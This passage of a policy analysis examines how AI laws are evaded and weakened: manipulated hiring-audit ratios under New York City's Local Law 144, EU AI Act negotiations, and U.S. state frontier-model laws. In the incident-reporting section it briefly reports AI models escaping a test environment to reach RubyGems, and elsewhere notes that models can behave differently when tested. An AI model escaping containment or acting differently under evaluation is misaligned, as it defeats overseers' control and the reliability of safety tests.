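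The city did little to find out more. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The responsible city agency had looked at 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so even a perfect review of them would have missed an employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt.

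The agency accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain or to look for violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper describes the audit in much the same way. The agency has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more money and more staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). It is not yet clear whether the agency will use the new money and staff to police hiring software.

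#### Choosing the applicants

An employer that publishes a ratio still has some choice about whom to count. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for jobs at a company, and it accepts 60 women and 100 men.

| Who is in the calculation | Women accepted | Men accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied to the company | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Only people who passed an automatic keyword filter | 60 of 80 (75%) | 100 of 120 (83%) | 0.90 |
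| Everyone who applied to this company or nine others using the same tool | 960 of 2,000 (48%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 0.96 |

The company makes the same decisions in every row, but only the first ratio is below 0.80. The company can get the second ratio by treating the keyword filter as a separate tool that the law does not cover. In the third row, the other nine companies each accept half of their women and half of their men, so combining their results with the first company's raises the ratio. Local Law 144 allows auditors to pool employers' data like this, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit.

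Missing information can hide as much as pooling does. Suppose a tool accepts 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% and the ratio 0.60. If it accepted all 50 women, the rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 63% and the ratio 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

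For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scored above the median. But few employers hire half of their applicants. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 48 women and 52 men score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the company interviews only the top 20, and these are 5 women and 15 men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The published ratio of 0.92 would be correct, but it would tell readers almost nothing about the gap in interviews.

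However, Gerchick and colleagues found an unfavorable result, at least one ratio below 0.80, in 53% of the published audits. Employers could publish these figures freely because the law does not penalize a low ratio. If it did, they would have a much stronger reason to choose a pool that made their ratios look better, so a drafter should not assume that employers would report as candidly under a real harm test.

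#### Choosing the test

If an employer has too little real data, Local Law 144 lets the auditor use "test data" instead. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which tends to give every group the same result however biased the tool is.

An auditor who uses real data can still choose which results to report. Suppose software accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, a true ratio of 0.75. A sample of 100 men and 100 women would show a ratio of 0.80 or higher about a third of the time by chance. An auditor who drew five such samples and published only the best one would report at least 0.80 about 85% of the time, and every number in the report would be genuine. AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested, so even an honest test may understate the harm.

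A drafter can remove most of these choices by having the regulator pick the sample and requiring the auditor to test the tool on the employer's own applicants, at the cut-off the employer uses. The auditor should also have to state how many samples it drew.

#### Not reporting an incident

Some rules rely on companies to report their own incidents, and the company usually has the best evidence that anything happened. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the AI Act required about an incident in May 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the research exemption covers such tests, no report was due, so the lawyers' dispute also affects which incidents are officially counted. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's scientific advisers worry that many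 other incidents may go unreported.

Whether a company reports an incident depends partly on the size of the fine for hiding it. Suppose reporting would cost the company $20 million in lost business, and the incident has a one-in-ten chance of coming out anyway. Silence then has an expected cost of 0.1 × ($20 million + the fine), so the fine must exceed $180 million before reporting is cheaper. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's 3% of sales exceeds $180 million for companies with yearly sales above $6 billion. That is probably enough for the largest developers, but not for a smaller one with a dangerous model.

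### Which evasions are easier to see and repair

| Way round the rule | Can outsiders see it? | Cost to the evader | Would an amendment repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching recordings instead of live video | They can see the law but not the timing of searches | Some delay | Yes, by removing the distinction |
| Adding a token fact to a profile | Only with access to the model | Very little | Partly, since a court must still judge what is token |
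| Calling a model's use a test | Rarely, unless the model escapes | Little before release | Yes, by basing the exemption on who is affected |
| Deciding that a hiring law does not apply | No | A legal opinion at most | Yes, by making every large employer file a return |
| Choosing a favourable pool or sample | Only with the raw data | Very little | Partly, since each choice the law fixes leaves others open |
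| Not reporting an incident | Only if a victim or an employee speaks up | Nothing, unless someone finds out | Partly, with larger fines and a duty on victims to report too |

Arguments about a definition tend to happen in public, because a government or company that relies on one eventually has to defend it. Campaigners could object to Hungary's law as soon as they had read it. A manipulated measurement is harder to notice, because a ratio of 0.96 looks the same whether it came from fair software or from nine other companies' data. Evasion of a ban can also be hidden, as with Austin's searches, which came to light only through a newspaper. Enforcement can be hard to see as well. Two member states were already investigating six possible breaches in April 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Two EU countries probe AI Act’s bans, but legal challenges loom*), but the Future of Privacy Forum could find no announced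 action almost a year later.

Organizations also usually give up less by manipulating a measurement than by changing a practice to avoid a ban. Police who switch from live video to recordings can no longer stop a person while she is still in the street, whereas an employer that changes its pool of applicants to alter a test result can go on hiring exactly as before.

A loophole in a definition is easier to fix than one in a measurement, since legislators can often close it with a sentence, although adding that sentence to the EU's bans takes a new law. For measurements, giving someone else control of the data helps more than writing detailed instructions. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place, and keep old audits available. New York could go further and require the raw counts, so that anyone could recalculate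 the ratio for a different pool.

### Does an evaded rule still do some good?

Supporters of bans can reasonably reply that evasion takes effort, so people do less of what the ban forbids. That may be why only 13 searches came to light in Austin.

Rules about measurement can also discourage use. Some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools after Local Law 144 took effect, even though the city was not enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. This is not clearly a success, because the law was meant to make the tools fairer, and the managers who replaced them may be no less biased.

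The reply is stronger when evading the ban takes effort or money every time rather than only once. Austin's officers had to ask a favour for each search, and a burden like that reduces use for as long as the ban lasts. An employer that pays a lawyer $50,000 for an opinion that the law doesn't cover its software, and then screens 100,000 applicants, has paid 50 cents per applicant. A one-time expense like that hardly affects a large company.

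When a ban makes a practice harder, people also give up the uses they value least, which may not be the most harmful ones. If detectives stop searching for shoplifters and ask a neighbouring force only about murders, many supporters of the ban would be fairly satisfied. But a government that passed a law in a day to identify people at Pride marches is unlikely to give up because it has to wait until the evening for their names. Making evasion slower or harder does little to stop a government like that, so the ban needs a court or regulator outside the government's control that can read the search logs.

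## What advocates gave up to win bans

The European Parliament voted to restrict the police searches that the EU's ban does not cover, then accepted a deal that left them largely unrestricted. Supporters of bans in Massachusetts gave up more, because they lost the ban itself and got a rule requiring court orders instead.

### How to establish a concession

The best evidence of what advocates gave up is a comparison of successive drafts, since anyone can check which words disappeared and when, though not why. Negotiators' statements may explain why, but the people who made a deal usually call it a victory and its opponents usually call it a surrender. Press reports of a swap, based on unnamed officials, are weaker still. If two parts of a law changed at the same time and nobody involved has described an exchange, the link between them is only an inference.

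Negotiators may open with a demand they never expected to win, and dropping it is then a small concession. Supporters of a ban may also have wanted some of its exceptions all along.

In the EU, evidence of what advocates gave up is thinnest for the final negotiations. The Commission, Parliament and Council publish their opening positions but settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Mitka, a legal scholar writing before the final text of the AI Act was public, regretted that the institutions had not negotiated it transparently.

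### Live face recognition in the EU, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's 2021 draft banned four practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police (Gross, 2021, *AI Act proposal*). The ban on biometric identification already had exceptions. Police could still use it to search for victims, prevent imminent threats and look for people accused of crimes punishable by at least three years in prison, according to *Biometrics under the EU AI Act* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

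Parliament removed the exceptions and extended the ban to private companies, partly by making a bargain of its own. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) wanted police to be able to search recorded footage, lost a committee vote in May 2023, and then won this as a compromise on condition that a court approved each use, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. The other groups thought that settled the matter, but a week before the full vote the EPP proposed bringing back the exceptions for live use as well.

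MEPs voted 335 to 235 for the full ban, Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) reported in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said of the EPP, "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face."

Parliament therefore voted to ban all live use, but not use on recordings. It also voted to ban several practices that the Commission had not proposed banning, including emotion recognition by police and border guards, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the vote.

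#### The November swap

Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights* reported that Benifei made that promise at a conference five months later. But in the same month, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, which relied on Euractiv's reporting, Parliament was seriously considering narrow exceptions for live use. In exchange, it would get bans on untargeted scraping of faces, sorting people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition at work and in education.

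The AI Act contains all of these bans, along with exceptions for live use. This closely fits the reported swap and is probably the best evidence of a trade in the history of Article 5. But the Council may not have given up much. Its own proposal in the final talks included the scraping ban, so governments might have accepted that one without a trade.

By then the two lead negotiators had themselves offered exceptions for police, including for searches for specific victims, according to Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook's law enforcement section*. Parliament had in effect accepted that police would get some exceptions, and the remaining argument was over which ones.

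#### The final talks

The last trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and took 36 hours over three days. Negotiators first reached an outline agreement on rules for general-purpose models, which left policing as the main open issue. On 7 December, Eunews (2023) reported that Parliament was under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position on policing. Settling general-purpose models first probably hurt Parliament, which could no longer offer concessions on them in return for concessions on policing.

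Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published the text the Council proposed during these talks. According to press reports he cites, Dragoș Tudorache, the other lead negotiator, supported the Council's demands at least for a time, while Benifei opposed them. With the Council's text, we can follow the two main police uses through five versions.

| Version | Live identification by police | Searches of recordings |
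|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft, 2021 | A ban with exceptions for victims, imminent threats and suspects | High-risk |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | A ban without exceptions | A ban, except for serious crimes with a court's approval |
| Council's proposal, December 2023 | A ban with exceptions, including for suspects of 19 kinds of crime | High-risk, with a duty to notify authorities |
| Deal as Parliament announced it, December 2023 | A ban with exceptions that need a judge's prior approval | Only to find people convicted or suspected of a serious crime |
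| AI Act, 2024 | A ban with exceptions, including for suspects of 16 kinds of crime | High-risk, for any crime |

Parliament won some tighter limits on live use than the Council's text had set. The Act drops computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from the list of crimes. Police who start without approval in an emergency must ask for it within 24 hours, instead of the 48 the Council had proposed. But the Act also accepts approval from an independent administrative authority, while the Council's text required a judicial one.

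The Council's text also contained two phrases that later caused trouble. It allowed emotion recognition at work "for medical or safety reasons", and it limited the ban on crime prediction to predictions based "solely" on an AI system. Neither phrase appears in Parliament's summary of its own position. Parts of the Council's document drew on discussions with Parliament, so the Council may not have come up with both phrases itself, but Parliament accepted them.

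#### Searches of recordings

The clearest concession came after the deal. In its announcement of the agreement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament said searches of recordings would be limited to people convicted or suspected of "a serious crime". The Act's version of this limit omits the word "serious". Police must still ask for approval within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence, which is presumably what detectives most often want the software for.

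Negotiators were supposed to settle only technical details after 8 December. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had negotiated for her group, called it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency of the Council had let the written text depart from the agreement, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). The changes were already in the Council's full draft of 22 December, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*. In *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, the Reclaim Your Face coalition of campaign groups blamed pressure from governments, reportedly led by France ahead of the Paris Olympics.

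A drafter in a similar position should insist on settling the operative sentence, not just the principle, before announcing a deal. Parliament's negotiators had celebrated the deal by January, so contesting one adjective would have meant threatening the whole Act.

#### National security

The Commission's draft excluded only military systems, and the exclusion for national security came later. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi called the later exclusion "a get-out-of-jail-free card", Computer Weekly reported. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, so governments had a respectable legal argument for the exclusion, and many would probably have refused to sign without one. It was a loss for campaigners, but perhaps better bargaining could not have prevented it.

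### Was the deal a failure?

Reclaim Your Face argued that very little of Parliament's position had survived and that the Act would, for the first time in the EU, set conditions for using biometric mass surveillance instead of ruling it out. Amnesty International's Mher Hakobyan called the lack of a full ban "a hugely missed opportunity" and objected that European companies could still export systems the EU had banned, according to MaltaToday's *AI*.

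Benifei, one of the negotiators, said in ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023) that some governments, including Italy's, had wanted more freedom to profile citizens but met "an insurmountable wall". EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), though very critical, also says that the conditions on live use are narrower than governments had pushed for.

Both sides can be right, because they compare the Act with different texts. Compared with Parliament's position, the Act lost the full ban on live identification, the restriction on identification from recordings, and the ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards. Compared with the Commission's draft, it gained four bans and extended the one on social scoring to private companies. It is less clear whether the rules on live identification ended up stricter than in the draft. The exceptions are similar, except that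 a suspect's crime must now carry a prison term of at least four years, up from three.

The charge that the Act legalised live face recognition is only partly fair. Under Article 5, police may not use the technology live unless their member state has passed a law permitting some or all of the exceptions. But a government that wants such a law can now cite an EU text that allows one, which is politically useful even if it isn't a legal basis.

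### The dispute among campaigners

On 8 December 2023, during the talks, 70 organisations and 34 experts told the negotiators that no deal could be worth "legitimising digital tools of oppression", in a letter reproduced in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). Their main argument was that exceptions spread. Euronews' *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023), an opinion article, gave the example of Serbia, whose government had twice tried to use the exceptions in the Commission's draft to legalise thousands of face recognition cameras.

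Serbia is a good example of a government trying to borrow an exception, but it evidently had not succeeded by then, and it is not in the EU. Hungary gives reason for a different worry, because its best defence for identifying people at Pride marches is that police search recordings. In public, campaigners argued mostly about live cameras, but the concession on recordings may matter more.

Some groups asked for less. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe wanted the Act to ban "untargeted" face recognition, meaning generalised scanning, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. This is less of a compromise than it sounds, because even when police use live cameras to look for one missing child, which is a "targeted" search in the Act's sense, the software scans everyone who walks past. The group also signed the open letter,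 so the disagreement was more about the best wording than about whether to resist.

Whether a campaigner should accept a compromise depends on how she rates it against having no law. Suppose she values a full ban at 100, the compromise at 60 and no law at 0. She should accept unless refusing gives her a better than 60% chance of the full ban. In December 2023 the chance was surely far lower, because governments had to agree to any text and a European election was six months away. But if she thinks the compromise legitimises surveillance and values it at −10, she should refuse whatever the odds of a full ban. Supporters and critics of the deal could therefore agree completely about the politics and still disagree about how to value the compromise.

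Campaigners' views have softened a little since. Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* calls the bans "full of holes", but EDRi's activist guide, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, counts it as a gain that the need to ban some AI is now recognised in EU law, because industry and conservative politicians had opposed the idea.

### Nudification and the delay of 2026

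The nudification ban passed in the Digital Omnibus. The same package delayed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and by a year for AI inside products.

If this was a trade, somebody who disliked the ban should have demanded the delay as its price, or somebody who disliked the delay should have demanded the ban. The evidence for either is poor:

- The Commission's original draft had the delay but no nudification ban, so the delay was not a response to the ban.
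- Parliament put the ban in its negotiating position in late March 2026 and treated it as a red line, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.
- The talks of 28 April failed after about twelve hours because of AI built into regulated products. Only the details of the ban's wording were still open, according to Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*.
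- The lead negotiators described the two measures side by side. Michael McNamara called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate", while Arba Kokalari praised the pause in the high-risk requirements, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

Nobody seems to have opposed the ban strongly enough for its advocates to need to offer concessions. The Council of the EU now lists it as "a key provision" of the law in *Artificial intelligence*. Negotiators bargained hardest over industry. Kokalari told Agence Europe that Parliament had wanted to move twelve product laws out of the AI Act's direct reach, and that the Council agreed to move only the one on machinery, as Germany had demanded. Parliament was now pushing for more deregulation than the governments were, the reverse of 2023.

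The ban and the rest of the package look like separate measures that were passed together, with the ban more dependent on the package than the reverse. The package would very probably have passed without the ban.

The ban may still have made the package easier to vote for. Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). In that final vote, members who wanted the ban but not the delay could only accept both, reject both or abstain. The tally does not show why members abstained, so counting the abstentions as protests would be a guess. More than forty civil society groups had signed a letter against the Omnibus in April, and the ban did not address their complaint about weaker protection of fundamental rights.

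The treatment of machinery seems to be a substantive concession, although The Next Web concluded that every concession in the package was procedural. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into separate machinery rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Köver reported that the European consumer group BEUC also objected to a clause that appears to let the Commission take more AI systems out of the Act's scope later without new legislation.

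Other critics thought the package did too little for business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes mostly cosmetic. A trade association quoted in IAPP's *MEPs reach preliminary political agreement on AI omnibus* also complained about the decision to bring back a registration duty for certain systems that are not high-risk.

The delay did make the 2023 deal worse for advocates. In that deal, Parliament accepted high-risk duties instead of a ban on searches of recordings. The Act's bans already apply, but until those duties start, it puts hardly any limits on such searches. A campaigner who accepts duties in place of a ban should ask for them to start on the same day as the law's bans.

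### Massachusetts and Maine

In December 2020 the Massachusetts legislature passed a police reform bill that prohibited nearly all use of face recognition by police and other public agencies. Police could still have the motor vehicle registry search its driving licence photographs with a warrant. Governor Charlie Baker, a Republican, returned the bill and said he would not sign a ban on face recognition, so the ban's advocates had to compromise.

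Legislators had little bargaining power because the House had passed the bill by 92 votes to 67, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the session was nearly over. They gave up the ban to save the rest of the bill, including a new commission that could take away a police officer's certification. Baker signed it on 31 December.

Under the law that resulted, police need a court order, which a judge can grant if the information sought is likely to be "relevant and material" to a criminal investigation. That is easier to show than the probable cause required for a warrant. Police don't need an order in an emergency or to identify a dead person. They have to send their requests to the registry, the State Police or the FBI. Supporters of the ban lost the vote, but the law also set up a commission to study the technology. In 2022 the commission agreed with part of their case, recommending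 a return to a warrant requirement and telling defendants when police had used face recognition.

Maine's legislature passed its law in 2021 without a recorded fight on that scale, and Governor Janet Mills let it take effect without her signature. The law forbids state and local officials from possessing or using face recognition. It makes exceptions for identifying missing, endangered or dead people, for fraud checks on driving licences, and for serious crimes where police have probable cause to believe that the person pictured committed the crime. Police may not run the search themselves and must ask the FBI or the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles to do it.

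These exceptions were much less clearly concessions. A privacy campaigner gives up nothing by accepting an exception for identifying a corpse. But the exception for serious crimes permits the searches that police most want, and groups such as Selinger and Hartzog's allies would object to it however accurate the software was. The American Civil Liberties Union of Maine supported the law anyway, so it presumably thought the ban was worth accepting the exception.

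Maine's ban and Massachusetts's court-order rule are closer than their names suggest. Under both, a detective with a picture of an unknown robber can have an outside agency search for him. Maine sets a higher standard of proof but lets police decide whether they have met it, while Massachusetts sets a lower one and has a judge decide. Both states control this ordinary kind of search more tightly than the AI Act does, although campaigners won a ban in the EU and lost one in Massachusetts. Supporters of Virginia's ban, which the legislature replaced within about a year, might have preferred a weaker rule that lasted.

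### What each ban cost

The Maine column lists what the law leaves out, which supporters may never have demanded.

| | EU, 2023 | EU, 2026 | Massachusetts, 2020 | Maine, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Most searches of recordings; emotion recognition by police and border guards | Machinery left the directly applicable high-risk rules | The ban itself | Little |
| **Exceptions** | Searches for victims and suspects; serious threats | Providers with reasonable safeguards | Emergencies; identifying the dead | Serious crimes; missing and dead people; licence fraud |
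| **Actors covered** | Private companies; national security bodies | No clear loss | Public agencies other than police | Private companies |
| **Timing** | No clear loss, since the bans applied first | High-risk duties 12 or 16 months later | No clear loss | No clear loss |
| **Enforcement** | Approval need not come from a judge | No clear loss | A court order in place of a warrant | No clear loss, since courts cannot admit the results of unlawful searches |

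The losses in the 2026 column differ from the others because they fell mostly on people whom the new ban does not protect. The ban protects a woman from someone using AI to undress her in a photograph, but the forklift driver and the job applicant wait longer for their safeguards. Groups that campaign on a single practice can easily overlook such losses, since none of their own members are affected.

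## What advocates gave up to win harm-based rules

Supporters of bans in the EU and Maine mostly gave up coverage, by accepting exceptions for particular searches and users. Supporters of harm-based rules gave up some coverage too, but they gave up more on the consequences for a company that does harm or takes a serious risk. This is clearest in successive drafts of the rules for frontier models, which three American states now regulate in much the same way.

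### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit safety plans and be able to switch off models they controlled. The state attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). An early version would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' annual reports.

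Two weeks before the final votes, Wiener accepted a long set of amendments. The list comes from Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group that supported the bill. These were the main losses:

- The attorney general could seek fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.
- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing state agency took over three of its duties.
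- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had.
- Developers no longer faced a charge of perjury over false statements of compliance.

The first change probably mattered most. Suppose a developer skips the safety tests it promised to run, the fine is $10 million, and the omission has a 1-in-100 chance of causing harm. If the attorney general can fine the omission itself, the developer risks $10 million whenever someone finds out. If the fine depends on harm, the expected fine falls to $100,000, which may be less than the tests cost. A court could still order a developer to stop a violation that threatened irreparable injury, but only if somebody discovered it in time.

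The new standard of care was a smaller loss. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concluded that it would probably make safety less rigorous but increase legal certainty, because courts have centuries of experience with "reasonable care". Calvin said the standard changed because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody could foresee every harm. Supporters also gained requirements that developers publish their safety plans, with some redactions, and that auditors follow binding rules.

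Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, on 29 September 2024. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models. The August amendments had done almost nothing to address that objection. They responded instead to complaints from companies, researchers and open-source developers. But Newsom must have had other reasons for the veto, since a year later he signed a law that covers only models above a computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue.

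### What was left in SB 53

Wiener made the largest concession of 2025 before the final bargaining began. When he announced the amendments that turned SB 53 into a frontier-model bill, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The bill would require developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but it would not make them liable for harm their models caused.

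Legislators then cut the bill again in the last weeks of the session. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members about to vote, lists thirteen recent changes. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes some of them in more detail.

| | Before the late amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
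| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Updating who is covered | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
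| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments for models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law stricter. The change on stolen weights defeats much of the purpose of reporting, because under the final text a developer need not report a theft until someone has been hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. If the state learned of the theft within days, it might be able to warn people.

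It is much harder to tell who asked for each cut. Wiener's communications director said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked about individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This is a good argument, and the experts Newsom had appointed after his veto made it too, though large companies would obviously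 like their smaller rivals to carry the same burdens.

Anthropic, which supported the bill, preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It argued that without a law, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety programmes. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 a life. This is a little misleading, because the fine is for breaking the law's duties, such as failing to follow a published plan, not for the deaths.

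### New York's three versions

New York's RAISE Act kept more of its original force for longer. Its text had three main versions, all from the New York State Senate: the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as introduced in March, a later print of the same bill that the legislature passed in June, and *S. 8828*, the rewrite that takes effect in January 2027.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Rewritten, 2026 |
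|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the cost of computing power used in training | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
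| Incidents to report | Those showing an increased risk of critical harm | The same, plus critical harm itself | Mostly those that cause death or injury |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | The same | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Who oversees them | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general suing for fines |

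The provision in the first row was the only true harm-based test in the bill. It would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the release of a dangerous model before anyone was hurt, regardless of the developer's paperwork. The final law has no equivalent. If a developer concludes that its model is dangerous, publishes an accurate summary of that conclusion and releases the model anyway, it breaks the law only if the release goes against its own plan.

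The fines shrank most for the biggest developers. Under the March text, a company that had spent $2 billion on computing power to train its frontier models could have faced a first fine of up to 5% of that amount, or $100 million. The June text would have cut that maximum to $10 million, and the final text cut it to $1 million. For a company that had spent just over $100 million, the March maximum was about $5 million, so June's fixed $10 million maximum was higher.

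Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This was a fair criticism of "unreasonable risk", which the bill did not define. A developer whose model gave some help to a would-be poisoner could not have known in advance whether the risk was reasonable. But Hochul and the legislature could have kept the prohibition and told the new office, which they gave the power to write rules, to define the term.

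The office is still a gain. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's law gives its state agency no comparable power to make rules, and a regulator with its own staff was what SB 1047's supporters had lost. New York will also charge large developers for the cost of the office, so the office will depend less on the yearly state budget.

Hochul signed the June bill in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments the following March. The legislature presumably agreed because she could have vetoed the bill. Unlike Wiener in 2024, New York's sponsors at least knew that their concessions would produce a law.

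### Illinois and the first required audits

California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, and New York's had dropped one that would have started immediately. Illinois then passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

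The bill's sponsors made several concessions. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that amendments moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill creates no civil liability. They also added competence requirements for auditors after a Republican senator complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from being one. The amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, so supporters wanted some of the changes.

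The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* lets auditors see unredacted documents, but developers may forbid them to copy the documents or take notes. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. One auditor under that law tested a tool on random scores.

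A bigger weakness is that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency section, which mostly means writing a plan and following it. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, gave the example of a company that keeps all its promises yet releases something risky. He wants outsiders to judge the risk itself and whether a model is ready for release, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

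The trade association TechNet objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon, who represents AI startups, said young companies could not afford the audits. Few startups earn $500 million a year, so his complaint is mostly about the future, when he expects that revenue to be common. The bill's House sponsor answered that boutique firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, Capitol News Illinois reported.

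OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, including its audits. An OpenAI representative told senators that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel". Illinois probably succeeded in large part because the largest developers wanted one set of rules, the state copied most of the other two states' wording, and the audits were a limited addition to the companies' existing duties.

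Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab thought the sponsors had settled for what was "politically achievable". He worried that such modest standards could become the long-term norm. If every state copies the same text, advocates of any improvement have to overcome the argument that it would break uniformity. Kudon made that argument against the audits.

### Discrimination: Colorado and Texas

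Colorado passed the broadest American harm-based law on AI in May 2024. Developers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so its supporters had already given up private lawsuits. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 legislators postponed the effective date from February to June 2026, and in 2026 replaced the act with a narrower one.

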